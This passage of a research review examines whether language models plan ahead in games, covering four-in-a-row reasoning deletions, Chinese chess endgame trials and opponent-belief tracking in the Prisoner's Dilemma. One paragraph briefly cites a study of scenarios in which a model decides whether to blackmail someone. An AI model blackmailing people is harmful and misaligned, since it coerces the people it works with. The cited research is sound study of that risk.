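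Van Opheusden and colleagues are cautious about the result. They note that it is higher than players' own reports of their planning and than some earlier estimates. Their program often keeps searching after its choice has settled, and a version that stops sooner gives lower depths. They also say that the plan is concrete only for the first few moves. However, they found some independent support for deep planning by tracking the eyes of ten players. The squares the players looked at matched the program's planned moves up to seven plies ahead, though the match was closest for the nearest moves.

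The figure for language models has the opposite problem, because it omits anything a model works out without writing it down. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the human and model trees come from different procedures. A fairer test would ignore the traces and fit van Opheusden and colleagues' program to the models' moves as well. The gap might well remain, but its size is uncertain.

Chen and colleagues also write that human expertise rests on deeper search, which overstates what van Opheusden and colleagues found. Their 30 participants improved by about 90 Elo points over five sessions. They attributed 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention, meaning that players overlooked fewer patterns. In another experiment, people planned more deeply when they had 20 seconds per move instead of five, but they didn't play better.

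How far ahead people look also depends on their experience with a game. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 302 people played unfamiliar board games once each. The researchers compared 9,892 of their moves with the predictions of two programs, one that looks a single step ahead and one that looks about five plies ahead. The one-step program typically gave people's moves about 1.7 times the probability that the deeper program did. Its advantage shrank late in the game, when there are fewer moves to consider.

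On this evidence, the models choose moves much as human beginners do. Beginners may be the right comparison, since the models received only the rules and the current board on each turn and couldn't learn from earlier games. But a beginner saves effort by looking only one step ahead, while a model that writes out deeper lines of play and doesn't use them wastes tokens.

### Which rule fits the moves

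The choice rules provide the first evidence that models don't use their deeper lines. Chen and colleagues fitted these rules to 13 models, leaving out Llama 3.3 70B because it produced fewer than 20 usable trees. For all 13, the myopic rule predicted the moves better than the full-tree rule. In 1,236 turns only the myopic rule picked the move that the model made, and in 512 turns only the full-tree rule did. The fitted value of γ was close to zero for every model. The rules that used the tree also beat the no-tree rule, so the list of candidate moves helped predict the model's choice even if the replies to those moves didn't.

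The method could have produced the opposite result. Chen and colleagues generated artificial moves by applying the full-tree rule to the models' real trees, then fitted both rules to those moves. The full-tree rule fit better for all 13 models. When they generated the moves with the myopic rule instead, that rule fit better for 12. The exception was Kimi-K2-Instruct, which had only 211 usable turns.

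Chen and colleagues also tried a different heuristic, in case the original patterns, which came from research on people, favoured the myopic rule. The new one counted every mix of pieces that could occupy a line of four. The myopic rule still fitted all 13 models better, but for three of them γ was no longer zero. It was 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. They describe these values as small, but a γ of 0.44 would cut the probability of move A in the earlier example from 0.88 to 0.56. At least one model may therefore have given its lookahead some weight.

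The full-tree rule is also biased because the trees are uneven. If a trace includes a reply to one move but not to another, the rule compares a position after the opponent has responded with one before. A reply usually makes the model's position worse, so the rule penalises the moves the model examined more closely, which are probably often the ones it likes best. The rule could then predict badly even if the model did use its lookahead, for example to confirm that a promising move survives the obvious reply. The discounted rule has the same bias whenever γ is above zero. The tests with artificial moves don't address this, because they assume that a player who uses the tree does so by minimax. Refitting the rules on turns where the trace includes a reply to every candidate move would help, if there are enough of them.

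The name "myopic" may also overstate how short-sighted the rule is, because a model that follows it can still anticipate an obvious reply. The heuristic counts the opponent's threats in a position where the opponent is about to move. If the opponent has an unblocked three in a row, it will win on that turn, and a large enough penalty for such threats makes the model avoid moves that allow them, without any explicit search. Models whose fitted weights on the opponent's threats were larger relative to those on their own threats won more games, which suggests that this matters.

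### Deleting parts of the reasoning

As a second line of evidence, Chen and colleagues deleted parts of three models' traces and checked whether the models still made the same moves. This test doesn't depend on any scoring formula.

They first had Claude Opus 4.7 label each paragraph as describing the board, analysing one candidate move, comparing candidates or announcing the final decision. Claude also listed the imagined moves in each paragraph and the ply at which each occurred. On 150 paragraphs that a person had also labelled, Claude agreed with the person about every final decision and found 98.2% of the imagined moves.

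The researchers then put the shortened trace back into the model's reasoning section, closed that section and had the model answer at once. It had at most 64 tokens, so it couldn't redo the analysis. They tested four versions of each trace:

1. They removed only the final decision. The move changed in at most 2.1% of turns, so the models weren't just copying their own conclusion.
2. They also removed the whole branch about the chosen move, meaning every paragraph that analysed it and every comparison that mentioned it. The move now changed in 32.0% to 60.2% of turns, depending on the model.
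3. They put back the paragraphs from that branch that mentioned only first moves. The rate fell to between 2.5% and 4.5%.
4. They also put back the paragraphs that mentioned only the opponent's replies. The rate fell slightly further, to between 2.1% and 3.7%.

As a control, they did the same with the largest branch about a move the model had not chosen. The table shows how often each of the three models changed its move.

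| Version of the trace | Chosen branch (%) | Largest unchosen branch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole branch removed | 32.0, 38.8, 60.2 | 1.2, 0.0, 0.4 |
| First-move paragraphs restored | 4.1, 2.5, 4.5 | 2.1, 0.0, 1.7 |
| Reply paragraphs restored as well | 3.7, 2.1, 2.4 | 1.7, 0.0, 1.7 |

The large effect of removing the chosen branch is good evidence that the written reasoning influences the move. But the three models still chose the same move in 40% to 68% of turns when no analysis of it was left. They may have worked out the move again from the description of the board, which stayed in the trace and sometimes included a scan for threats.

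Restoring the shallow paragraphs undid roughly nine tenths of the effect. The further drop in the last step is small enough to be noise, since restoring text in the control sometimes raised the rate by about a point.

### What the deletions can miss

The main weakness of the experiment is that a paragraph can mention only a first move and still contain the result of deeper analysis. Suppose a model spends three paragraphs working out that (1,4) forces a win, then writes that (1,4) looks very strong. The last paragraph names no later moves, so the researchers would restore it in the third version. The model could then choose (1,4) again based on that assessment, which came from the lookahead. The experiment shows that a model no longer needs the deeper paragraphs once it has written the shallow ones, but the deeper paragraphs may still have affected what the shallow ones say.

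The restored text might also work simply by naming the move. If researchers delete every mention of one of four candidate moves from a trace, the model is less likely to choose that move. Restoring a single sentence that mentions it could reverse this, even if the sentence doesn't evaluate the move. Researchers could test this explanation by replacing the restored paragraphs with a neutral mention of the same square.

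The last step restored only paragraphs that mentioned the opponent's replies alone, and left out those that combined several plies. No version restored sentences such as "if I play here, they must block there, and then I win", which are the clearest kind of lookahead. This doesn't undermine the main finding, since most moves recovered without such sentences, but the experiment didn't measure what they would have added. Chen and colleagues also discarded any edit that removed more than 85% of a trace, which may have excluded some of the turns with the longest analysis of a single move.

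A stronger test would delete the deeper analysis and let the model rewrite the rest of its reasoning. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) used this approach, called resampling, on scenarios in which a model decides whether to blackmail someone. Inserting sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt, had little effect on the decision when the sentences were handwritten or taken from other traces. The effect was much larger when the researchers had the model generate its own continuations and kept one that expressed the same idea.

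The result suggests that artificial edits can understate how much a model's reasoning matters, though it concerns insertions and may not apply equally to deletions. Macar and colleagues also found that models often bring back an idea after it is removed, so they resampled repeatedly until it stayed out. In four-in-a-row, researchers could remove the deeper lines of play in the same way and check whether the model still judges its move the same. If it does, that would greatly strengthen the case that the lookahead is irrelevant.

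### Other models and other games

The 13 models without complete traces included GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4. The findings therefore cover mostly open-weight models from 2025, and proprietary models from that time or newer models may plan differently.

Chen and colleagues also note that they studied only one game. On a small board where threats are easy to see, evaluating each candidate move carefully once may be enough for most turns. Lookahead might matter more in a game where the obvious move is often a trap.

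*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers partial support from chess. The researchers trained small models to solve chess puzzles, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded a model for solving the whole puzzle. The models reason only in chess moves, so software can read their search trees without a judge. In the two models whose traces the researchers examined in detail, reinforcement learning made the trees wider but left their depth roughly the same. The models got better at proposing good moves and choosing among them, but they still seldom wrote out a full four-ply solution.

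This matches the finding that better players search more broadly. Shen and colleagues didn't test whether models ignore their deeper lines, so their result isn't independent evidence that they do. Their models also learned the format of their reasoning from artificial examples, so we may learn little from its shape about how a general-purpose model reasons.

Evidence from a different task supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked models to judge whether unfamiliar board games were fair. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes simulated how a game would go, but more often used other methods, such as comparing the game with a familiar one.

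### Is it a mistake to ignore lookahead?

Chen and colleagues offer several explanations for why a model would write out deeper lines of play but not use them. The model may be unable to carry values back up a tree spread across thousands of tokens. It may have learned a method other than minimax, such as reacting to the most obvious threat. Or it may be sensible for the model to ignore its lookahead because the lookahead is unreliable.

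The last explanation is plausible because errors build up. If a model predicts each new position correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will have the right position after four plies only about 66% of the time. At the 31% accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B in the general game-playing tests, the chance would be less than 1%. Those tests used different games, and adding a piece to a four-in-a-row board is easier than many of their moves, but errors would still build up. The model also has to predict the opponent's replies, and a line that depends on the wrong reply is of little use even if every position in it is correct.

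In a tic-tac-toe trace from Nagar and Tan, a trained model misdescribed the board but still chose an optimal move, apparently without relying on its description. The board had one O and six empty squares, and the model wrote that it had two Os and one empty square.

If unreliable lookahead is the reason, Chen and colleagues' proposal to explicitly reward models for using deep lookahead during training could backfire. A model that trusted inaccurate lines would probably play worse, so its lookahead would have to become more accurate first. They don't report how accurate the models' lookahead was, but their data should be enough to estimate it. Whenever a model predicted the opponent's reply to the move it then played, the prediction can be checked against the opponent's actual reply in the game log.

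## Chinese chess endgames: from the right first move to a win

In October 2026, Chai and colleagues measured how often models correctly predict an opponent's reply, which the four-in-a-row study had not done. They used XiangqiBench, a set of endgames from Chinese chess, or xiangqi. Every trial starts from a position in which the model can force checkmate, and counts as a success only if the model wins against a strong chess engine.

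All but three of the 119 positions come from one classical treatise. Twelve models played each position three times with full board information and three times with much less, for 8,568 trials in all. With full information, they won 178 of 4,284 trials, or about 4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 22.1% of its trials, GPT-5.5 won 9.0%, Qwen 3.7 Max 6.2% and Claude Opus 4.7 5.3%. No other model won more than 3%.

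### The game and the harness

The board has nine columns, a to i, and ten rows, 0 to 9. The model plays Red and tries to checkmate the opposing general. The general moves one step at a time along a row or column and can't leave a three-by-three area called the palace. Rooks move as in Western chess. A horse moves like a knight, except that a piece directly in its way blocks it.

The cannon, the unfamiliar piece, moves like a rook but captures only by jumping over exactly one piece, called the screen. It gives check when a single piece stands between it and the general. The defender can answer such a check by removing the screen, according to the rules guide at World Mind Games. A player with no legal move loses, even when not in check.

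Chai and colleagues used Pikafish, an open-source engine, to confirm that Red has a forced mate and to play Black. The mates take 3 to 11 plies, with a median of 9. In 106 of the positions, Black would also have a forced mate if it were Black's turn, so one slow move by Red can lose the game.

With full information, the harness shows the model the board and a list of legal moves on every turn. Before making its real move, the model can use the other commands described earlier, but it may simulate only one line per turn. The simulator reports whether each move in the line is legal, what the position looks like afterwards and how many legal replies the other side has.

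### One trial from start to finish

In one of Gemini's winning trials, Black's general starts on e7. The trial goes as follows:

1. Gemini moves its horse to g6, where it attacks the general. Black has to move the general to f7.
2. Gemini simulates three plies. Its rook goes to f8, Black's horse on h9 takes the rook, and its cannon goes from i9 to f9. All three moves are legal.
3. Gemini plays the rook to f8. The general can't take the rook or return to e7, because Gemini's horse covers both squares. Black's horse has to take the rook, as in the simulation.
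4. Black's horse had been blocking the cannon's path along row 9. Gemini now plays the cannon to f9, with Black's horse on f8 as the screen, and Black has no legal reply.

The second move gives away a rook, so it looks bad unless the player considers the moves that follow. Looking more than one ply ahead is probably more useful here than on most turns of four-in-a-row.

Two other models began the same position with the same horse move. Qwen 3.7 Max simulated all five plies before it moved, and the game followed its line. DeepSeek V4 Pro moved its rook to e8 on the second turn and wrote that this gave check. The move didn't give check, because a rook on e8 attacks only along row 8 and column e, and the general was on f7. Black checkmated DeepSeek on the next move.

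### A good first move and a lost game

For each position, Chai and colleagues stored the engine's preferred first move as a reference. The models played it in 26.1% of trials with full information, compared with 3.3% expected from random legal moves. But they won only 13.9% (155 of 1,117) of the trials they began this way, a shortfall Chai and colleagues call the conversion gap. When a model began with any other move, it won 0.8% of the time, so the reference move was close to necessary for a win.

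Gemini and GPT-5.5 played the reference move about equally often, in 45.1% and 42.9% of trials, but Gemini won more than twice as many games. A test that grades only the next move, such as Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) for Western chess, would have missed most of this difference.

Any player that makes mistakes would show some of this gap. The typical position requires five moves from Red, so four remain after the first. A model with a 61% chance of finding each of those four would win about 14% of the time, even if it had no special difficulty following through on a plan. The win rate does fall as the mates get longer, from 11.1% for mates in 5 plies to 1.8% for mates in 11.

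Mistakes were also hard to recover from. In 81 positions, Black threatens to checkmate on its next move, and 23.8% of the trials from those positions ended on the second ply because the model's first move didn't stop the threat.

A more serious problem is that a model may play the reference move without having found the mate. The instructions were to keep the attack forcing, and most of the models responded by giving check. Gemini's first move was a check in 95.5% of its trials, although only about 11% of the legal first moves were checks, or about three of the around 30 legal moves in a typical position. If the reference move is always a check, a player picking a check at random would play it roughly a third of the time.

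Gemini and GPT-5.5 did better than that, so they were probably not just guessing, but the other models may often have been. Across all 12 models, about 73% of first moves were checks. Picking checks at random at that rate would match the reference move about 23% of the time, close to the actual 26.1%. A model that picks the right check by luck has no winning plan to carry out, so its later loss is not a failure of conversion. A stricter measure would count a first move as found only if the model also wrote or simulated a correct continuation.

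### Winning once and winning every time

Chai and colleagues use two measures to separate what a model can do from what it does reliably. The first, pass@3, is the share of positions that a model wins at least once in three trials. The second, pass^3, is the share that it wins all three times. For a position with *n* trials and *c* wins, the general formulas are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

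pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. Suppose a model wins two of its three trials. Any two trials include at least one win, so pass@2 is 1. Only one of the three pairs has two wins, so pass^2 is 1/3. The reported scores are averages over all 119 positions.

Gemini won 46 positions (38.7%) at least once in three attempts (pass@3), but only seven (5.9%) in all three attempts (pass^3). GPT-5.5 won 21 positions at least once and three positions every time.

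Gemini's wins were concentrated on certain positions. If it had had the same 22.1% chance of winning every trial, and the trials were independent, it would have won at least one of the three trials on 1 − 0.779³, or 52.7%, of positions (about 63) and all three on 0.221³, or 1.1% (about one). It actually won fewer positions at least once and more positions all three times.

Even on those positions, Gemini was far from reliable. Of the 46 positions it won at least once, it won 20 once, 19 twice and seven three times. Its average win rate on these positions was 57%, and Chai and colleagues compare its results with independent trials at that rate, which would give 16, 21 and nine. But 57% is slightly too high because it leaves out positions that Gemini lost all three times. A 50% chance of winning each game fits better. It would give about 20, 20 and seven, plus about seven positions that Gemini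 would lose three times by chance.

On this reading, Gemini has an even chance of winning on about 53 positions and almost no chance on the other 66. Other mixtures would also fit the results, and three trials are too few to measure its chance on any one position. Requiring a win in all three trials is also a strict test of consistency, since a model that wins a position 80% of the time would pass only about half the time.

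### What the models simulated

With full information, the models requested 11,342 simulations. The harness rejected 4,593 because the model had already used its one simulation for that turn. Of the 6,749 it accepted, 32.3% stopped on an illegal move.

Longer lines were more likely to contain an illegal move. Single-ply lines were legal 96.3% of the time, but only 47.6% of lines of three or four plies and 37.4% of longer ones were legal throughout. If every ply were as reliable as the first, about 86% of four-ply lines would be legal. The first move is easy to get right because the model can copy it from the list of legal moves, but after that it has to work out the new position.

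A model can simulate a legal line but still predict Black's reply incorrectly. In 1,677 cases, a model simulated a fully legal line that included a reply by Black, then played the first move of that line on the real board. Black's actual reply differed from the simulated one in 49.3% of these cases.

The predictions that didn't match weren't necessarily bad, because Black may have several equally good defences. The simulator can test only one line per turn, so a model that saw two good defences had to leave one of them untested, even though verifying a forced mate requires considering every legal reply. The 50.7% agreement isn't strong evidence of foresight either, because a player in check often has few legal replies, and a model choosing at random between two would be right half the time.

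GPT-5.5 usually made no predictions. In 71.9% of its accepted simulations, it entered only its own next move, which was enough to see the new position and count Black's legal replies. These simulations may be useful, but they contain no plan beyond that move.

A legal line is also not necessarily a good one. In two trials from another position, Gemini simulated a fully legal line before its first move. It won one trial and resigned the other, in which it had started with a different move.

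There is some evidence that the simulator helped anyway. Chai and colleagues retested Gemini and GPT-5.5, each on about 20 positions that it had won at least once before. Without the simulator, Gemini's win rate fell from 48.3% to 33.3% and GPT-5.5's from 39.7% to 25.4%. Only GPT-5.5's drop was statistically significant.

The Chinese chess simulator could help a model without predicting the opponent's moves, as results from a household task in a text-based environment suggest. In *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) had models choose among four actions, each with a note on what would happen next. True notes raised the accuracy of three models by 8 to 11 percentage points, while notes that the models wrote themselves changed it by at most 1.2 points. The most important information was whether an action would work at all, which the models either already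 knew or predicted wrongly. The simulator provides this information correctly, even though the model has to supply both sides' moves.

Opponents add another source of error. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) includes a test in Diplomacy, a board game in which all players reveal their orders at once. A model simulated several plans and chose the one with the best predicted result. When it had more plans to choose from, the predicted gain rose but the real gain did not. The same could happen in Chinese chess if a model prefers the line in which it imagines the weakest defence.

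### More simulation, but not more wins

Gemini and DeepSeek V3.2 spent nearly the same share of their commands on simulation despite their very different win rates. DeepSeek V4 Pro's share was similar, at 43%. Longer lines didn't distinguish the better models either.

| Model | Win rate (%) | Trials with a simulation request (of 357) | Average plies per accepted simulation | Trials with at least one fully legal line |
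|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.1 | 332 | 3.57 | 299 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.0 | 356 | 1.52 | 353 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 6.2 | 290 | 4.20 | 188 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.3 | 357 | 3.38 | 241 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.8 | 354 | 3.12 | 266 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.8 | 213 | 3.93 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.3 | 352 | 1.92 | 292 |

Mistral Large 3 simulated long lines but almost never completed one without an illegal move. DeepSeek V3.2 simulated lines in nearly every trial and usually produced at least one legal line, but it won only once.

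Models with more wins tend to have more accepted simulations in total, with a rank correlation of about 0.6 across the 12 models. But models that play better survive longer, so they get more turns in which to simulate. The share of commands is a fairer measure because it depends less on the length of the game.

Models can fail to benefit from a simulator even when there is no opponent to predict. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let models try out actions on an exact copy of the environment in tasks such as Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Most models did worse on average with the simulator than without it; the exceptions were in the GPT-5 family. Many rarely used the simulator, unlike the models in the Chinese chess trials.

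Wins and losses differed more in what the models did besides simulating. The command for recording a thought made up 14.9% of calls in winning trials and 7.6% in losing ones. Simulation requests beyond the limit of one per turn, which return no information about the position, made up 8.6% of calls in wins and 14.2% in losses.

The contrast was larger for Gemini. Thinking made up 14.0% of its calls in wins and 2.4% in losses, while over-budget simulation made up 8.7% in wins and 19.0% in losses. GPT-5.5 recorded thoughts at similar rates in wins (24.4%) and losses (21.2%).

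These results don't show that more thinking caused the wins. A model might keep requesting simulations because the position is difficult or because it is already losing. The combined figures also mix models of different strength, and Gemini alone accounts for 79 of the 178 wins. The thinking command doesn't capture all of the models' thinking, either. The instructions required it before every move but also invited the models to reason in ordinary text, and in 45.6% of turns the models used only the move command.

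### Taking away the board

In the restricted setting, the harness showed the board only at the start. Afterwards it reported moves and captures, and the models couldn't query the board or simulate moves. The average win rate fell from 4.15% to 1.82%, which suggests that models lose track of the pieces.

However, the restricted version also changed the instructions, which described the standard opening position of a full game even though the first message showed the actual endgame. Many models apparently played from the position in the instructions. Of the first-turn moves that the harness rejected, 70.5% would have been legal in the standard opening but not in the endgame, compared with 2.6% in the full-information setting. Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5 each forfeited more than 300 of their 357 restricted trials before making a single legal move.

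Chai and colleagues therefore ran an ablation on the same positions as the simulator test, using one corrected set of instructions. They separately removed the board updates and the commands for querying and simulating.

| What the model had | Gemini 3.1 Pro win rate (%) | GPT-5.5 win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Board updates and commands | 48.3 | 39.7 |
| Board updates only | 33.3 | 25.4 |
| Commands only | 35.0 | 34.9 |
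| Neither | 41.7 | 38.1 |
| Original restricted setting | 20.0 | 9.5 |

Both models did almost as well without board updates or commands as they did with everything, and far better than in the original restricted setting. Much of the original drop therefore seems to come from the prompt and the feedback, at least for these two models. The ablation didn't include weaker models, which may still struggle to remember the position.

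The same table weakens the case for the simulator. With board updates, each model scored about 15 points lower when the commands were removed, but without updates, both did slightly better without the commands. Averaged over the two conditions, the commands added only about 4 points for Gemini and 6 for GPT-5.5. With around 60 trials in each cell, chance could explain much of this pattern, and Chai and colleagues don't interpret it.

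### Weak points in the benchmark

Pikafish searched each position for less than a second by default, so its report of a forced mate is not a proof. Chai and colleagues also checked all 119 positions by hand, which makes a false report unlikely. The reference moves are less certain, because a position can have more than one winning first move.

Two positions account for a disproportionate share of the wins. Pikafish couldn't load them, so a simpler program played Black. The models won 54% of full-information trials on these two positions (39 of 72), but only 3.3% on the other 117. Some of those wins also came from a rule against perpetual check, under which a player who keeps giving check in a repeating position loses. Comparisons between models should probably exclude these two positions.

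The harness also had a bug that made it report "No" whenever a move gave check, including in the simulator. This didn't change which moves were legal or who won, but it may have misled models that were trying to give check on every move. Separately, Qwen 3.7 Max lost 25.5% of its full-information trials because it entered invalid actions or no command at all. Like the Qwen models that overspent in AdvGameBench, it might have scored higher with no improvement in strategy.

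The positions come from old books with published solutions, so the models may have seen the solutions in training. The low win rates suggest that the models remembered little, but memory could still explain their wins in a few of the positions that they won every time.

Stronger models have since appeared. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these two models lead Epoch AI's index of general capability. Neither was among the 12 models that played these endgames, and their win rates could be much higher. If they are, it would be most useful to compare how often they win after the reference first move with how often Gemini did, which was at most about half the time.

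## The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma: how beliefs about an opponent change within a trace

In the Chinese chess endgames, planning meant predicting Black's next replies. In a repeated game, a model can also work out the rule its opponent follows and choose its moves accordingly. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, November 2026) follows a model's guess about its opponent sentence by sentence through its reasoning. The researchers report that the model often found the right answer and then abandoned it. This clearly happened in at least one round, but their figure for how often it happened is weaker evidence than it appears.

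### The game and the opponents

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does. When the game repeats, defecting can be a mistake because the opponent may respond to it.

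Tirapongprasert and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open-weight reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. It played 250 games, 50 against each of five opponents:

- Always-cooperate cooperates in every round.
- Always-defect defects in every round.
- Random cooperates half the time.
- Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the model's previous move.
- Grim cooperates until the model defects once, then defects for the rest of the game.

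Each game lasted 30 rounds, but the prompt said only that there was a 70% chance of at least one more round. It gave the payoffs and the last ten rounds of play, without naming the game or the opponent's strategy.

The always-cooperate, always-defect and random strategies ignore what the model does, so defecting is the best reply to all three. The best reply to grim is to cooperate until grim starts defecting, and then to defect.

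Tit-for-tat takes more working out. With a 70% chance of each further round, the expected length of the game is 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 rounds. From the start, the expected totals are:

- Steady cooperation: 3/(1 − 0.7) = 10
- Steady defection: 5 + 0.7 × 1/(1 − 0.7) ≈ 7.3
- Alternation, starting with defection: 5/(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 9.8

Tit-for-tat responds only to its opponent's previous move, so no more complicated plan can beat the best of these. Cooperation beats alternation only narrowly, and the two would tie if the chance of another round were two thirds. Steady defection is clearly worse, even once both players are defecting. At that point, a player facing tit-for-tat can expect 3.3 points from continuing to defect. If it cooperates from now on, it gets nothing this round but can expect 0.7 × 10 = 7 points in total.

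Models may not do this calculation. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), when the chance of another round rose from 50% to 75%, people's cooperation rate rose from 27.4% to 37.6%. The models' rate barely changed, going from 38.4% to 37.8%.

### Three ways to read a trace

In the first method, Tirapongprasert and colleagues split each reasoning trace into sentences, cut the trace off after each one and asked the model two multiple-choice questions: which of the five strategies the opponent was using, and whether to cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability the model gave each option. They call these questions probes, but unlike the probes for hidden cards described earlier, the questions don't require training a separate predictor.

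In round 14 of one game against an always-cooperate opponent, the model spent its first ten sentences restating the prompt. In the eleventh, it noted that the opponent had cooperated in almost every round, and the probability it gave to the always-cooperate strategy began to rise. That probability fluctuated while the model reread the history, then settled around the 34th sentence. Within about five more sentences, the model's probability of defecting jumped.

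The second method is ablation of single sentences. The researchers deleted one sentence, left the rest of the trace as it was, and measured how much the model's predictions changed for each word that followed. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where P is the original set of probabilities and Q is the set after the deletion:

KL = Σ P log(P / Q)

If the model originally gave probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two words, and the deletion changes both to 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37. If the probabilities don't change, it is zero. Deleting a sentence usually affects nearby sentences most, so the researchers counted two sentences as linked only if the effect was at least eight times the average for sentences that far apart.

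By this test, many of the sentences that reviewed the history in round 14 affected later sentences about the opponent. But the test keeps the later text fixed, as the four-in-a-row deletions did. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied the same 14B model on maths problems and compared two ways to measure how one sentence affects another. One hid a sentence from the rest of a fixed trace, and the other used resampling. The two measures agreed only modestly, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

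The third method, the Jacobian lens, looks for ideas that never reach the text. This model represents each token as a list of 5,120 numbers, which it revises in 48 layers before choosing the next token. The middle layers encode information differently from the last one, so the lens first has to translate them. For each layer ℓ, it uses a matrix:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the list for token *t* at layer ℓ, and h_final,t′ is the final list for the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much the final numbers would change if the earlier ones changed slightly. The researchers average it over many prompts and positions. Multiplying a middle-layer list by the resulting matrix, then applying the model's usual step for turning numbers into words, ranks the words the model is disposed to write, now or later.

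### Reasoning makes the model defect

The table compares the model's answers before it had written any reasoning with its answers at the end of the trace. The last two columns give the average probability of the best action.

| Opponent | Identified before reasoning (%) | Identified after reasoning (%) | Best action before | Best action after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 1.7 | 87.8 | 0.271 | 0.833 |
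| Always-defect | 90.6 | 96.0 | 0.342 | 0.936 |
| Random | 0.0 | 26.1 | 0.320 | 0.868 |
| Grim | 9.7 | 20.7 | 0.407 | 0.879 |
| Tit-for-tat | 49.3 | 51.4 | 0.713 | 0.352 |

Reasoning made the best action much more likely against four opponents and much less likely against tit-for-tat. Tirapongprasert and colleagues conclude that reasoning is useful against the first four and describe tit-for-tat as the exception.

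A simpler description, that reasoning made the model defect more, fits all five rows. Defecting is the best action against always-cooperate, always-defect and random, so the table shows the probability of defecting rising from around 0.3 to between 0.83 and 0.94. Against tit-for-tat, it rose from 0.287 to 0.648. A model that learned nothing about its opponents but became more likely to defect as it reasoned would also improve against four opponents and get worse against the fifth.

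The model learned to recognise always-cooperate, going from almost never identifying it to usually doing so. It also defected less against tit-for-tat than against the others. But choosing the best action can depend little on knowing the opponent. The model identified random only 26.1% of the time and still gave the best action a probability of 0.868.

The score against grim is also misleading because the model gets credit for responding well to a situation it created. Once the model has defected, grim defects for the rest of the game, and defecting becomes the best reply. In the first ten rounds against grim, the model's average probability of defecting was already 0.63. Mutual cooperation would have earned it 3 points per round instead of 1.

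Other models also cooperate less when they write out their reasoning. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play four repeated games against each other, with and without written reasoning. In the worst of the four games for Llama 3.3 70B, with 80 past rounds visible, it cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 6.9% with it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it cooperated fully with reasoning.

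### Does belief drive action?

The model's belief about its opponent usually settled before its choice of move did. Tirapongprasert and colleagues found the point in the trace after which each probability stayed at its final value. For belief, the median point was 29% of the way through the trace against always-defect, 40% against always-cooperate, 67% against random, 82% against grim and 88% against tit-for-tat. The median for action was 98%.

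Despite the 98% figure, the model may have had a preferred action before the end. A probability that drifts from 0.90 to 0.99 may count as unsettled even though the preferred action never changes. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) uses a looser measure, the first point at which a model's interim answer matches its final one. On five benchmarks, most of the models tested reached that point for half the questions by 40% to 60% of the way through the trace.

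A Granger test checks whether past changes in one quantity help predict later changes in another. Against every opponent, changes in belief predicted later changes in action better than the reverse. The difference was largest against always-cooperate and always-defect, the two opponents the model identified most reliably.

This is what we would expect if the model used its belief to choose a move, but it doesn't prove that it did. In its traces, the model tends to review the history, then identify the opponent, then calculate payoffs, so its belief would change first even if the history influenced its belief and its move separately. The model also cooperated more in tit-for-tat rounds where it identified its opponent, but a history with more cooperation might make tit-for-tat easier to recognise and also make cooperation more attractive.

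A stronger test is to change the belief and see whether the action changes. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) did this with GPT-5.4 in a repeated game of hide-and-seek, where one player tries to match the other's choice and the other tries to avoid a match. The opponents were programs, so the researchers knew exactly what each one believed about the model. When they gave GPT-5.4 this information, it chose the best action 96.3% of the time, up from 66.7%. This is a large effect, though the test covered only 54 decisions in each condition. Asking GPT-5.4 to report the opponent's beliefs itself didn't reliably improve its predictions.

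A correct belief can improve a model's choices, at least when it appears in the prompt. Sobotka and colleagues instead altered beliefs inside other models, which affected play much less.

A mistake can provide similar evidence without an experiment. In a tournament in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), each round had a 75% chance of being the last, so a match had an expected length of 1.33 rounds. In one case, Gemini miscalculated this as four rounds and cooperated, although it defected in almost all other cases. With the tournament's payoffs, which are the same as those above, cooperating with tit-for-tat would be right if the expected length were four rounds, but it is wrong at 1.33. This suggests that the written calculation shaped the move, but it is a single case that the researchers selected.

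### Finding the right answer and losing it

In round 10 of one game against tit-for-tat, the model clearly retracted a correct belief about its opponent. The probability of tit-for-tat rose to nearly 1 twice and fell sharply both times. It returned to 1 around the 50th sentence and stayed there until the 67th, when the model revisited one of its own defections, from round 3. By the 75th sentence, the model had abandoned the tit-for-tat hypothesis, and the probability of defecting was rising. The model could still see all nine earlier rounds, so it hadn't lost any evidence.

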